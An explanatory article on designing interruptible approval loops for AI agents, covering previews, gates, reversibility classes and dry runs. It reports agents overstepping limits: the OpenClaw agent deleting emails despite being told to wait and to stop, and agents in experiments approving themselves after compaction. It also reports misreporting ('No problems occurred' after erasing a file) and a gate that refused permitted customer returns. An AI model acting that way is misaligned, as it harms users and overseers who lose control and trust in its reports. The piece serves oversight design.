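# Interruptible approval loops for autonomous software agents

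## The five steps, and what it means to interrupt each one

An interruptible approval loop is a way of running an autonomous software agent that keeps people in control of what it changes. The agent proposes an action, previews its effects, obtains approval, acts, and verifies the result. At any step, a person or a program that monitors the agent can pause the work, redirect it or end it. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling software tools, which let it search a database, send an email or pay out money. These calls can change things outside the conversation, so a mistake can cause damage before anyone notices it.

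### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted that her own agent had bulk-deleted her email even though she had told it to wait for approval. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that ran on a Mac mini in her home and took instructions through a chat app on her phone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced two of her posts on his weblog and described her screenshot. She had asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The screenshot shows it running one mailbox command after another while she typed, one of them under the comment "Nuclear option". At 6:00 PM she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands.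 She then ran to the Mac mini. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* includes a later message in which she told the agent that she could not get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host". The agent replied that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

Nearly all of this, including the cause, rests on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and the PC Gamer reporter acknowledged that the story might not be real. She wrote that the routine had worked well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. Compaction happens in the harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, keeps its state and enforces its permissions. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that when a conversation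 nears that limit, the harness replaces the older turns with a summary. The full history stays on disk but is no longer part of the model's input.

Yue left the question open. In a reply that appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she told another user that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something. The agent's apology ("Yes, I remember. And I violated it") seems to contradict the compaction explanation, but it is poor evidence either way because her question had just repeated the rule.

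### An instruction in the prompt is not a gate

The mechanism she proposed does at least exist. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation with an open-weight model, a mailbox of 460 emails and the same rule about not acting until told. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), the harness compacted it into a summary, and a scripted user wrote "Keep going" or a similarly bland message. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had omitted the rule. The sessions all branched from only 20 summaries, so the 30% rate is rough.

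Even when the researchers restored the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted mail in 13 out of 100 sessions. In one of them, it wrote an approval-like statement itself and went ahead. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found surviving rules more dependable than Wang and colleagues did. Across seven models, no agent broke a rule in full view, but after compaction 30% of episodes ended in a violation, ranging from 0% for one model to 59% for two others. Chen counted no violations in 90 episodes where the rule survived the summary, and a violation rate of 38% where the summary dropped it. Chen's results may differ from Wang and colleagues' because Chen's episodes each end in a single tool call, while the earlier sessions could run for hundreds of turns. Chen also set compaction to be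 aggressive, so the 30% does not predict the rate in an ordinary product. Keeping the rule in view clearly helps, but in both experiments nothing except the model's own next choice could prevent the forbidden action.

A gate, by contrast, is a point where an action waits until a person or an automatic check approves or refuses it. The harness enforces the wait regardless of what the model remembers. OpenClaw already had one. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026), a page dated two days before Yue's post, compares it to a safety interlock. A command runs on the real machine only if the policy, a list of permitted commands and (optionally) the user all allow it. It is unclear whether Yue had it switched on. In a later edition of the page, commands run without approval by default.

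The agent promised to fix this by writing her rule into a notes file called MEMORY.md. Such a file effectively survives compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. But it is still text that the model has to read and weigh, so the kind of failure that Wang and colleagues saw in their 13 sessions remains possible.

### A stop sent as a message is a request

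OpenClaw's harness recognises stop commands by matching words. The code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the earlier list had six entries: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The whole message had to be one of those words. If Yue's copy used this list, none of her four messages matched it, and someone on X told her that a bare "stop" would have worked. The change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", which are two of her messages word for word, so her case probably prompted it, though the developers do not mention her. "Do not do that" still did not match, but it is now on the list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*.

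A message that doesn't match the list goes to the model as ordinary text, at a time set by the harness. In January 2026 the default was to hold incoming messages until the current run ended, according to documentation preserved in a derivative project's copy, OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026). It is not known which setting Yue used. Under the default, her pleas would have reached the model only after it had finished deleting.

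OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes the newer default, which delivers a message sooner, but only after every tool call in the model's current turn has run. If the model has requested fifty deletions in one turn, all fifty will run before it receives the word "stop", and it must then decide how to respond. An enforced stop, which the harness carries out without consulting the model, needs a separate mechanism. Even with OpenClaw's word-matched stop, the developers advise asking the agent to kill processes already running in the background, so ending those still depends on the model.

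### Actions, effects and commit points

The model only produces text. When that text names a tool and supplies its inputs, the harness runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats. An action is one such tool call with its exact arguments, such as "refund £15 to customer 8841". "Refund the dormant customers" is at best a plan for an action. An effect is a change that an action makes outside the agent, such as a deleted record or a sent email. Looking up a customer's last login is an action that normally has no effect.

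The commit point is the moment after which the tool can no longer withhold an effect on its own. Suppose a shop's agent has 1,200 dormant customer accounts to close. For each one, it deactivates the account, refunds the balance and emails the owner. The deactivation commits when the shop's database saves the change, the refund when the payment provider accepts the request, and the email when the mail server takes the message. If the email tool holds outgoing mail for a minute, the email's commit point comes a minute later, and a stop still works during that minute. After the commit point, some effects are much easier to reverse than others. A clerk can reactivate an account, but nobody can unsend the email.

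Here is the loop on that job.

1. **Propose.** The agent searches the customer database for accounts that nobody has used in, say, three years, and drafts the plan: 1,200 accounts with three actions each, 3,600 actions in all.
2. **Preview.** The harness performs a dry run, an execution that reports what would change without changing it, perhaps on a copy of the database. The report gives the total refund and flags any account with an order still open.
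3. **Approve.** The plan waits at a gate while a manager reads the report. In some systems an automatic reviewer, a model or rule set that allows or blocks actions, takes the manager's place.
4. **Act.** The harness runs the approved actions against the live systems, account by account.
5. **Verify.** The harness looks at the outside world to see whether the accounts are inactive, the refunds have arrived and the emails went to the right people. The agent's own statement that it has finished does not count as a check.

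### Pause, revise, cancel, and why none of them is undo

An interruption is a signal from outside the agent that pauses, revises or cancels its work. Suppose the manager sends one when the agent has closed 400 accounts and is partway through the next.

Pausing holds the work so that it can resume. The harness has to record exactly where it stopped, including that account 401 has received its refund but not its email. It also has to recheck that record before resuming, because over a weekend's pause, for example, some of the remaining customers may have logged in and bought something, so their accounts would no longer be dormant.

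Revising means replacing the agent's instructions. The manager might decide that accounts holding more than £50 should stay open. The agent then needs a new plan for the untouched accounts, and the approval for the old plan should not carry over. Revising does not change the 400 accounts already closed, even if some held more than £50.

Cancelling ends the work permanently. The harness drops the remaining actions, and nothing may revive them later, including a program restart or a late click on an old approval request.

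None of these restores anyone's account. Undoing is new work with its own effects: 401 accounts to reactivate, up to 401 refunds to reclaim from customers who may have spent the money, and 400 more emails to explain the earlier ones. It should have its own preview and approval, since a hurried reversal can easily do more harm than the original mistake. When Yue killed the processes on her Mac mini, she cancelled the job but did not restore the emails already in the trash.

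Products do not always offer all three. OpenClaw's current settings for a message that arrives mid-run include one that revises the run, one that aborts it and starts again, and two that queue the message until the run ends, but none of these four pauses the run.

What an interruption has to deal with depends on the step at which it arrives.

| Step | What exists at that moment | What an interruption must discard or preserve | What can go wrong |
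|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | A half-written plan, say 700 of the 1,200 accounts | Cancel: discard the plan. Pause: keep it, with a mark that it is incomplete | The harness takes the fragment for the whole plan and sends it on for approval |
| Preview | A sandbox copy of the customer database, with the changes applied to the copy | Cancel: delete the copy. Pause: keep the report and the time of the copy | The copy lingers with customers' data in it, or the "preview" reaches the live payment system |
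| Approve | A waiting request, with no effects yet | Cancel or revise: withdraw the request. Pause: keep it, and check the facts again before release | The manager clicks "approve" on a request for a cancelled or superseded plan, and the plan runs |
| Act | A partly finished batch: 400 accounts closed, one in between, 799 untouched | Cancel: discard the actions that have not started. Always: preserve the record of every effect so far | A restart pays the same refund twice, or a customer loses an account and never hears why |
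| Verify | An unchecked result: the agent has sent every action, and nobody has confirmed the effects | Always: preserve the record and the list of checks still to make | Everyone assumes success, and failed refunds come to light when customers complain |

### Before and after the commit point

If the shop stops the agent in any of the first three rows, it loses only some computing time and a few minutes of a manager's attention, and it can start over, provided the preview had no real effects. Once an effect has passed its commit point, stopping cannot undo it, and the shop can only repair the result. This is the central difficulty in building such a loop, and the reason the approval step belongs before the action.

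The line is less clear than that suggests, because the dormant-accounts job has up to 3,600 commit points and the agent crosses them one at a time. A stop that arrives while the agent is processing the 401st customer is too late for the first 400 but early enough for the remaining 799. People also tend to notice trouble by its effects, as when Yue started typing after the commands were already running. For the 401st customer, the harness may be unable to determine whether the refund went through. If the connection drops after the harness sends the refund request but before the payment provider answers, the money may or may not have moved, and sending the request again could pay the customer twice.

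## Proposing actions that can be stopped and reversed

To hold back a model's proposed actions, the harness needs to store each one in a database, as a record with ordinary data fields, until someone releases it. The harness can show the record to a manager, reject it or let it expire. No action is taken in the meantime because the record is not yet a tool call.

*Authority at Commit Time* (2026) gives a formal version. A proposal contains the task, the snapshot of data the agent worked from, the facts the action depends on, and the action. The agent may prepare the proposal from old data, but only a separate service can carry out the action, and only if those facts are still current at that moment. Changes to other data don't block the action. For example, the refund to customer 8841 can go ahead if another customer updates an address, but not if customer 8841 logs in.

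### The proposal record

Here is a record for that refund, one of the 3,600 actions in the dormant-accounts job. The harness has already deactivated the account.

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The payment provider's refund function | Fixes which program will run |
| Exact arguments | Customer 8841, £15.00, to the original card | Leaves the model nothing to fill in later |
| Target | The shop's live payment account | Separates the real system from the test system |
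| Assumed current state | Account inactive, balance £15.00, no open order, no login for three years; read at 10:02 | Lets the harness recheck the facts before acting |
| Expected change | Balance falls to £0.00 and £15.00 goes to the card; nothing else changes | Gives the later check something to compare with |
| Reversibility class | Compensable | Determines how strict the gate is |
| Means of reversal | Charge £15.00 to the card and restore the balance; fails if the card declines | Shows the reviewer what a mistake would cost |
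| Expiry time | 12:00 the same day | Makes a late click on "approve" harmless |
| Idempotency key | A label computed from the action's identifier and contents | Lets the payment system recognise a repeated attempt |

The model supplies the first three rows. The harness should fill in the rest from the database and from a list that the shop's staff maintain, because a model that has misunderstood the task will probably misdescribe the consequences too. The key in the last row follows the recipe in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026). The expiry time is needed as well as the state check because the state check covers only the facts that somebody thought to list.

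The "Means of reversal" field is easy to fill in badly. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequence as well as its command, since cancelling a tool call does not remove data that someone has already copied. "Call the charge function" would be a poor entry for the refund because it omits the possibility that the customer has spent the money.

A record also protects only the route it describes. If the agent can run raw database commands too, it can set a balance to zero without proposing a refund. The system in *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) translates each proposal into a standard action, and counts that action as covered only if every other route to the same effect requires the same authorisation or is closed.

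### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) bases its classes of actions on sagas, a 1980s database technique that pairs each step of a long transaction with a step that offsets it. An action is reversible if another action can return the outside world exactly to its previous state. It is compensable if it can't be exactly undone, but a follow-up action can bring the world to an acceptable state at some cost. It is irreversible if no such follow-up exists or the cost is prohibitive. Lookups, which change nothing, form a separate class.

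They derive from these definitions the principle that an agent's past actions limit how far it can change course, however good its model is. The principle follows almost directly from the definitions, and their experiment is better evidence of whether the labels are useful. Agents worked through simulated planning, travel and publishing tasks, and partway through received a new instruction that contradicted a compensable action they had already taken. One method used the labels to find the earliest conflicting action and undid only the work from that point on. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for undoing everything and starting again. A judge model scored the results of the first method 3.07 out of 5 and those of the second 3.17, a difference within the noise. Passing on the new instruction without undoing anything scored 2.78. The simulated tools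 came already labeled, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a label is wrong.

Researchers disagree on how to label even a sent email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) and *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) treat a message to an outsider as irreversible. The stricter label suits the shop better because, even if the shop apologizes, the customer has still read that the account is closed. Overly strict labels can require unnecessary approvals from the manager, but they reduce the risk that a mistake goes through without review.

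### The same tool can belong to different classes

Suppose the agent deleted the accounts instead of deactivating them. Without a backup, the deletion would be irreversible. With one, it might be reversible, but Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions: the saved copy must be complete, the agent or its harness must already have the authority to restore it without asking anyone else, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the changed state. They also require the backup to be confirmed *before* the deletion runs. If the backup fails, the action returns to its stricter class.

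Their tests show that undoing an agent's action can lose data. When someone else had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the agent's saved copy erased that person's work in all eight trials. A method that merged the two sets of changes preserved the later work, and left the file alone when both edits touched the same line. In a database, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had since added, even though the database then looked the same as it had at the start. Closing a browser tab sometimes lost an unsaved draft, depending on the browser and the type of text box. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results don't show how often it fails in ordinary use. The shop could likewise lose the weekend's orders if it restored Friday's customer table on Monday.

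The harness also cannot rely on tool publishers to supply the class. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a publisher mark a tool with hints such as "read-only" or "destructive", but it has no hint for "compensable". Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints on 481 tools with their own draft labels and found that 118 differed. For 20 tools, following the hints would have skipped an approval that the draft label required, and for 41 it would have added one that the label did not require. The draft labels are also unreliable. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. The class field is therefore best treated as a claim that the shop can test, for example by closing and restoring a dummy account before the job begins.

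### Deriving the recovery path before the action runs

POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues built, works out a means of reversal automatically and blocks the action if it cannot find a good enough one. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down in advance what could undo it. When the agent requests one or more calls, POLAR goes through them from last to first, looks up an undo step for each, and checks the conditions for that step against the current database. Each step *u* receives a score φ(*u*) between 0 and 1:

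- For an exact inverse, the score is *w*, the human author's confidence in the entry.
- For an action that can be undone only under a condition, it is *w* if the condition holds now and 0 otherwise.
- For a compensating step, it is *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee.
- For an action that uses up something irreplaceable or reaches the outside world, it is 0.

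A recovery path π gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, φ(π) = min φ(*u*), and POLAR rejects any path that scores below 0.80. In the shop example, using invented numbers, deactivation has an exact inverse and scores 1. The refund has a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, which gives 0.855, so the two pass together. If the model also requests the email in the same turn, the path's score drops to 0 and POLAR rejects all three actions.

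Taking the minimum also gives 1,200 refunds the same score as a single refund. POLAR adds up the losses only to choose between recovery paths that have already passed. It never tries out the path, so the score is an estimate of how recoverable the action should be, based on the human author's entries.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and company. Average task reward, the benchmark's measure of whether the agent handled the request correctly, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four models and fell for the two that did best without POLAR. On retail tasks, it fell for five of the six models, by as much as 0.24. In those retail runs, POLAR most often blocked the tools for returns and exchanges,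 which a customer may well have asked for.

Another comparison weakens even the airline result. For one model, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses. No airline tool has one, so the gate refused nearly every change, yet reward rose by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 for the full version. Perhaps the right answer to many airline requests was to change nothing. The experiment does not show that finding a recovery path is better than refusing every change, and task reward does not measure harm prevented. POLAR can also ask the user for consent instead of refusing, but Kang and colleagues withheld those results because their records conflicted. For the shop, the recovery path seems more useful as information for the reviewer than as grounds for automatic refusal.

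### Separate authorisation for what cannot be compensated

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes an architecture that does not refuse irreversible actions outright. Whoever writes the policy classifies actions as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and non-compensable actions need explicit authorisation in the policy. A component called the "reasoning plane" decides on each action by considering the whole plan, and four existing layers of company infrastructure (network, identity, devices and data) enforce the decision.

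At the shop, permission to close accounts would then not include permission to email their owners. Tallam also warns that if an approval rule names one action, an agent can evade it by achieving the same effect another way. The shop should therefore require the extra authorisation for contacting customers by any means, not just through the "send email" tool.

Under Tallam's design, authorising an action also authorises its compensation if the conditions for the action later stop holding. That makes sense for a single refund that the harness must reverse quickly, but not for a bulk reversal, which needs its own approval. Tallam tested only the core of the policy engine, without a live agent, so the case for the architecture still rests on Tallam's reasoning.

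### Approving a plan, a batch or a single action

With 3,600 records waiting, the harness has to decide how many to show the manager at once. The times below are guesses of ten seconds for a single action, two minutes for a batch and fifteen minutes for the plan.

| Unit | Accounts exposed per approval | Waits and reviewing time | What the reviewer must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | 1,200 | 1 wait, 15 minutes | The selection rule, the totals and a sample of cases |
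| Batch of 20 accounts | 20 | 60 waits, 2 hours | 60 exact actions and any pattern among them |
| Single action | 1 | 3,600 waits, 10 hours | One exact call, with little sense of the whole |

Managers can miss some mistakes when they approve actions one at a time, even though this looks safest. If the selection rule wrongly counts customers with unused gift cards as dormant, "refund £15 to customer 8841" will look fine every time, but the total on the plan might reveal the error. A manager who reads only the plan, however, is unlikely to notice that one customer is due £1,500 instead of £15.

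Asking for approval less often can let more attacks through. Waghmare and Sufi applied different approval rules to recordings of earlier agent runs. A rule that asked only about high-severity actions would have paused 1,209 harmless runs a total of 1,087 times and caught 9 of 29 actions linked to attacks. Their own gate would have paused the harmless runs 1,904 times and caught all 29, though 11 of those catches depended on treating web browsing as a possible leak. Nobody answered these requests, so the figures count interruptions but don't measure whether people would have made good decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that approval of every action is already showing strain in industry, and lists alternatives that include reviewing plans in advance and flagging irreversible actions.

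A mixture works best for this job. The manager approves the plan once, which fixes the selection rule and a ceiling on the total refund, but then releases each batch separately and reviews unusual accounts, such as those with large balances, one by one. The batch should set only how much one approval covers. The harness still has to check for a stop before every action, or twenty accounts may close after the manager presses the stop button. A clean first batch is also weak evidence that the sixtieth will be clean, just as good behavior on Yue's small test inbox was weak evidence about how her agent would behave elsewhere.

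### Leaving irreversible effects until last

Zhai and colleagues suggest restructuring work so that irreversible steps come late. With 60 batches of 20 accounts, each batch can run in this order:

1. Deactivate the 20 accounts, which also stops customers from spending the balances.
2. Refund the 20 balances.
3. Check that all 20 accounts are inactive and that the payment provider has accepted each refund for the right amount.
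4. Release the 20 emails.

Suppose a fault doubles every refund. If the agent closes accounts one at a time and nobody checks until the end, 1,200 customers will have received too much money and an email confirming it. With batches, the first check catches the fault after 20 wrong refunds and before any emails are sent. The shop can charge back the excess and correct the fault before writing to anyone.

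The emails can be held in an outbox until the check passes. *Mnemosyne* (2026) describes the same arrangement for a hotel booking, where the confirmation message enters the outbox only after the system has accepted the booking.

This order leaves more work half finished. If the manager stops the job during the first refund of batch 21, 20 accounts are inactive and one customer has been refunded, whereas an agent working account by account would have left only one account incomplete. But the shop can reactivate those 20 accounts, and no owner in the batch has received an email. Holding all 1,200 emails until the end would keep more of the job repairable, but the first customers would be locked out for hours without an explanation. Smaller batches shorten the wait for an explanation but require more approvals.

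Some irreversible steps have to come first. If the shop wants to give customers a month to object, it must email them before it closes any accounts. That email needs its own proposal and approval, and the replies may well change which accounts belong in the plan.

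## Previewing what an action would change

The record for customer 8841's refund has a field for the expected change, but its contents are unverified until a preview tests them. To produce a preview, the harness can request a dry run or a computed plan from the tool, list the differences between the current and proposed states, actually run the job on a disposable copy, or have a model predict the outcome.

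### Commands hide their effects

Many coding agents show users the command instead of a preview of what it would change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined the consequences using 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without approvals.) Of these reports, 205 came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. In total, 158 reports describe confirmed harm, 49 a working attack, and 83 a weakness not yet shown to cause damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed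 its work.

In 31 reports, one cause was an approval prompt that showed a command but not its effect on files. Some of these commands were long and hard to read, but short ones can be just as hard to assess. A user who approves `python3 setup.py` has authorised whatever code that file contains. Automatic filters that judge the text of a command have the same weakness, which Zhong and colleagues found in 52 reports. For example, a filter that blocks the usual delete command does not stop a line of Python that deletes the same file. The agent's description of what it did cannot make up for the missing information either. One agent announced "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

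People are more likely to post about disasters than about uneventful runs, so 31 in 290 is not the rate at which prompts mislead users. In a larger group of 80 reports, users had switched approvals off, often because they were tired of answering them. Still, the reports cover 13 harnesses, so the problem is unlikely to be one product's bad design. At the shop, a manager could learn very little from a request to run `close_accounts.py`, but could judge the action from a preview that read "1,200 accounts become inactive and £18,000 leaves the payment account".

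### A preview must have no outside effects

If a preview has no outside effects, the harness can safely discard it at any moment, which makes the step interruptible. Running a preview that does have outside effects amounts to taking an action without approval.

When a dry run changes something real, the usual reason is that it called a live service. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, shows how easily this can happen. Before saving a requested change, it passes the request through checks called admission controllers, which can reject or modify it. Some of these are webhooks, which Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* defines as HTTP callbacks, meaning that Kubernetes sends the request to a separate program and waits for a response. During a dry run, Kubernetes can skip its own save, but it can't control what the other program does. If that program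 reserves a network address or opens a support ticket whenever it receives a request, it will also do so during a dry run.

The developers responded by requiring each webhook to declare that it has no side effects during a dry run. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) tells webhook authors to remove such effects before registering the declaration. The server rejects any dry run that would call a webhook without one. This protection depends on accurate declarations, because the server will still call a webhook that is wrongly registered as having no side effects. Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, the design proposal for the feature, also lists parts of Kubernetes itself that could have side effects, including the one that enforces quotas.

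Two more details in the documentation matter to anyone who connects an agent to such a system:

- Kubernetes treats a request that ends in `?dryRun=All` as a rehearsal, but a bare `?dryRun` with no value allows side effects. A model that leaves off the value would make the real change while believing it had asked for a preview. The harness should therefore add the setting itself.
- A dry run needs exactly the same permission as the real request. The shop can't give the agent a key that only previews deletions, so the harness has to hold the key and decide which kind of request to send.

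The shop's own tools could fail in the same way. A refund tool might "preview" a refund by placing a small temporary charge on the customer's card to see whether it works. An email tool might send its test message to the address on the account. It is safer to run previews against the payment provider's test system, with a password that the live system doesn't accept, and to block all other network traffic. If a call has no test version, the report should mark that part of the job as "not previewed".

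### Dry runs and computed plans

A Kubernetes dry run puts a request through the normal checks but stops just before saving the result. The server fills in missing settings, validates the object and returns what it would have stored. This is a good way to test whether the server would accept the request, but it reveals little about what would happen next, because much of the work in Kubernetes begins only after the save. The developers of Knative, an add-on for running web services, warn that during a dry run no programs start and Kubernetes contacts no external systems. A request to run a program that doesn't exist could therefore pass. The previewed object will also differ in some details from the one later saved, because the server generates new names, timestamps and some network addresses for each request.

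A refund tool's dry-run mode would have similar limits. It could check whether £15 exceeds the balance and whether customer 8841 exists, but not whether the bank would decline the card.

Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up servers and other infrastructure, computes a plan instead of doing trial runs of requests. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the current state of the things it manages, compares it with a written description of how they should be, and lists the changes that would make the two match. A team can use the plan just for discussion or save it to a file. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* adds that a later command can carry out the exact changes in a saved plan.

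A computed plan is only as accurate as the data it uses. Terraform can skip the first step to save time, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or wrong because it ignores changes made elsewhere. Even a fresh plan can go out of date before anyone applies it, which the approval step has to handle. For the dormant accounts, the plan would be a database query that picks the customers and adds up their balances, and it would miss anything the query doesn't read.

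A dry run leaves almost nothing to clean up, because the harness can simply drop the reply. A Terraform plan leaves slightly more. Terraform holds a lock while planning so that two people don't change the same things at once, and the saved plan file contains passwords and other sensitive values in readable text, even if the screen hid them. To abandon a plan, the harness should delete the file and check that the lock is gone. With any tool, an interrupted preview should also record how far it got, because "no problems found" means much less after 700 accounts than after 1,200, and readers can't tell which it was without the count.

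### Listing the differences

A reviewer usually needs to see what would change, and only that. A difference listing, or diff, compares the current state with the proposed one and leaves out everything that stays the same. For one customer it might read:

```
customer 8841
- status:  active
+ status:  inactive
- balance: £15.00
+ balance: £0.00
```

A diff needs a proposed state to compare with the current one, and that normally comes from another kind of preview. Kubernetes' `kubectl diff` command gets it from a server-side dry run, while a diff of a database can use a changed copy of it. Any mistake in the underlying preview carries over into the diff.

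Diffs can also miss changes, because they cover only the places that the program compares. Programmers often rely on Git, which tracks the history of a project's files, to see what an agent has done. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git misses files outside the project and files it is set to ignore. The ignored files are often the sensitive ones. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which the agent can delete.

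A diff between two moments also omits whatever happened in between. If a faulty script refunds a customer twice and then reverses one refund, the final balances look right. A diff leaves out unchanged records too, so it doesn't show when something should have changed but didn't.

Length is also a problem, because few managers will read 1,200 entries like the one above. Most of those entries have the same shape, so the harness can group them. It might summarize 1,199 refunds of under £50 and show the one refund of £1,500 in full. It can also compare each entry with the "Expected change" field in the proposal record and flag any account where something else would change too. The diff has no effects, so discarding it only requires deleting the file. In this case, the file contains customers' balances.

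### Running the job on a disposable copy

The most faithful way to preview a job is to run it in an environment where the changes don't matter. The harness copies the customer database, closes 1,200 accounts in the copy and checks the result. This runs the shop's actual programs, including any that people had forgotten the job would trigger.

Copying everything in advance would be slow, so many systems use copy-on-write. The agent starts with what looks like a full copy, but the system duplicates a file only when something tries to change it. Zhong and colleagues built a copy-on-write filesystem, YoloFS, to address the damage they had catalogued. When an agent's command changes a file, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store and records the change in a journal. The agent sees the new version, and the original stays untouched. At the end, the user reviews a list of files that the agent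 added, modified, deleted or renamed, and can commit the changes, abort them, or leave them staged and decide later. The agent cannot commit or abort its own changes. Aborting clears the store and the journal. Staged changes survive a crash because YoloFS can rebuild them from the journal.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent what that command changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong. OverlayFS, the layering system that comes with Linux, can stage changes too, but it merges them, which makes it hard to undo one command without losing the rest.

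To test this, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. One "formatter", for instance, deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stopped to ask the user in one project and let the damage happen in the other ten. With YoloFS, it noticed the problem in eight projects and restored the earlier snapshot, though it hadn't been told to look for damage.

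In one of the other three, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The agent saw the deletion in the list and took it for normal deployment behaviour. In the other two, it assumed that overwriting settings was expected. The preview was accurate each time, but an accurate list doesn't show whether the changes are right. YoloFS still held the changes back for the user to reject. However, no real users took part, so the experiment doesn't show that a person would have spotted the problems. The projects were also only 10 to 41 lines of code, and the researchers had designed them to go wrong.

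YoloFS seems to do little harm in ordinary work. On 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the user had to step in 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. OpenAI's Codex did equally well on both measures without YoloFS, by running commands in a restricted environment and asking the user only when a command had to run outside it.

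YoloFS covers only files. If a staged command also calls the live payment provider, the transaction goes through, and aborting the session won't reverse it. Reading can also do lasting harm, because an agent that has seen a password can pass it on. YoloFS therefore asks the user before a command reads sensitive locations, and blocks the read if the user doesn't answer in time.

For data in a single database, an open transaction can do the same job as a copy. A transaction groups several changes so that they take effect together or not at all. The harness opens one, deactivates the accounts, records what changed and then rolls back, which restores every row. If the harness crashes before rolling back, the database normally rolls back by itself. But the database may keep the affected rows locked while the transaction is open. If the manager takes fifteen minutes to read the report, a customer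 who tries to log in during that time may be unable to. So the harness should save the report and roll back at once, then run the changes again after approval. A rollback also can't undo effects outside the database, such as an email that a program sent during the preview.

A preview in a disposable copy won't reflect anything the copy leaves out. If the shop keeps its orders in a separate warehouse system, a copy of the customer database will behave as if there were no orders. A job that runs overnight in the real system may never run in the copy. Before deleting a copy, the harness has to end any programs still running in it, since they could otherwise recreate files or keep calling other systems.

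### Predicting the result with a model

Some systems, such as another company's website, can't be copied and offer no dry run. A language model can still guess what a click there would do. Researchers use the term "world model" for a model that predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action.

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three models predict what an action will change. The models saw a web page, an action and two possible next pages, one of which was a similar-looking page from elsewhere in the same session. They picked the right page 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Longer forecasts were worse. When the models had to write out a whole procedure for a task, only 50% to 65% of the procedures agreed with the software's own instructions. With relevant tutorials to read, the figure rose to between 85% and 95%, but the tutorials came from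 the same collection as the reference answers, so some of that rise probably reflects copying. There were also only 40 tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the three models being tested, did the marking.

Their system, R-WoM, uses tutorials to keep the predictions realistic:

1. It searches a library of manuals and how-to guides for passages about the task.
2. The agent suggests one or more next actions.
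3. For each suggestion, a model that has read the passages describes the next few states it expects to see.
4. The model ranks these imagined futures against one another, and the agent carries out the first action of the best one.

Mei and colleagues tested R-WoM on two standard sets of computer tasks, using only tasks that had tutorials. On 87 desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 28% without simulation, 31% with an earlier system that simulated without tutorials, and 39% with R-WoM. On 113 web tasks, R-WoM beat the next-best method by only about two percentage points. Simulating further ahead improved results up to about three steps, then made them worse. With the later Claude 4.5 Sonnet, R-WoM raised success on the desktop tasks from 59% to 68%, but the agent read more than twice as much text. A version that simulated only when the agent was undecided between different actions reached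 66%, and the agent read hardly more text than it did without simulation.

These results measure whether the agent finished its tasks. No one who had to approve an action saw the predictions, so the results do not establish that a predicted preview helps a reviewer.

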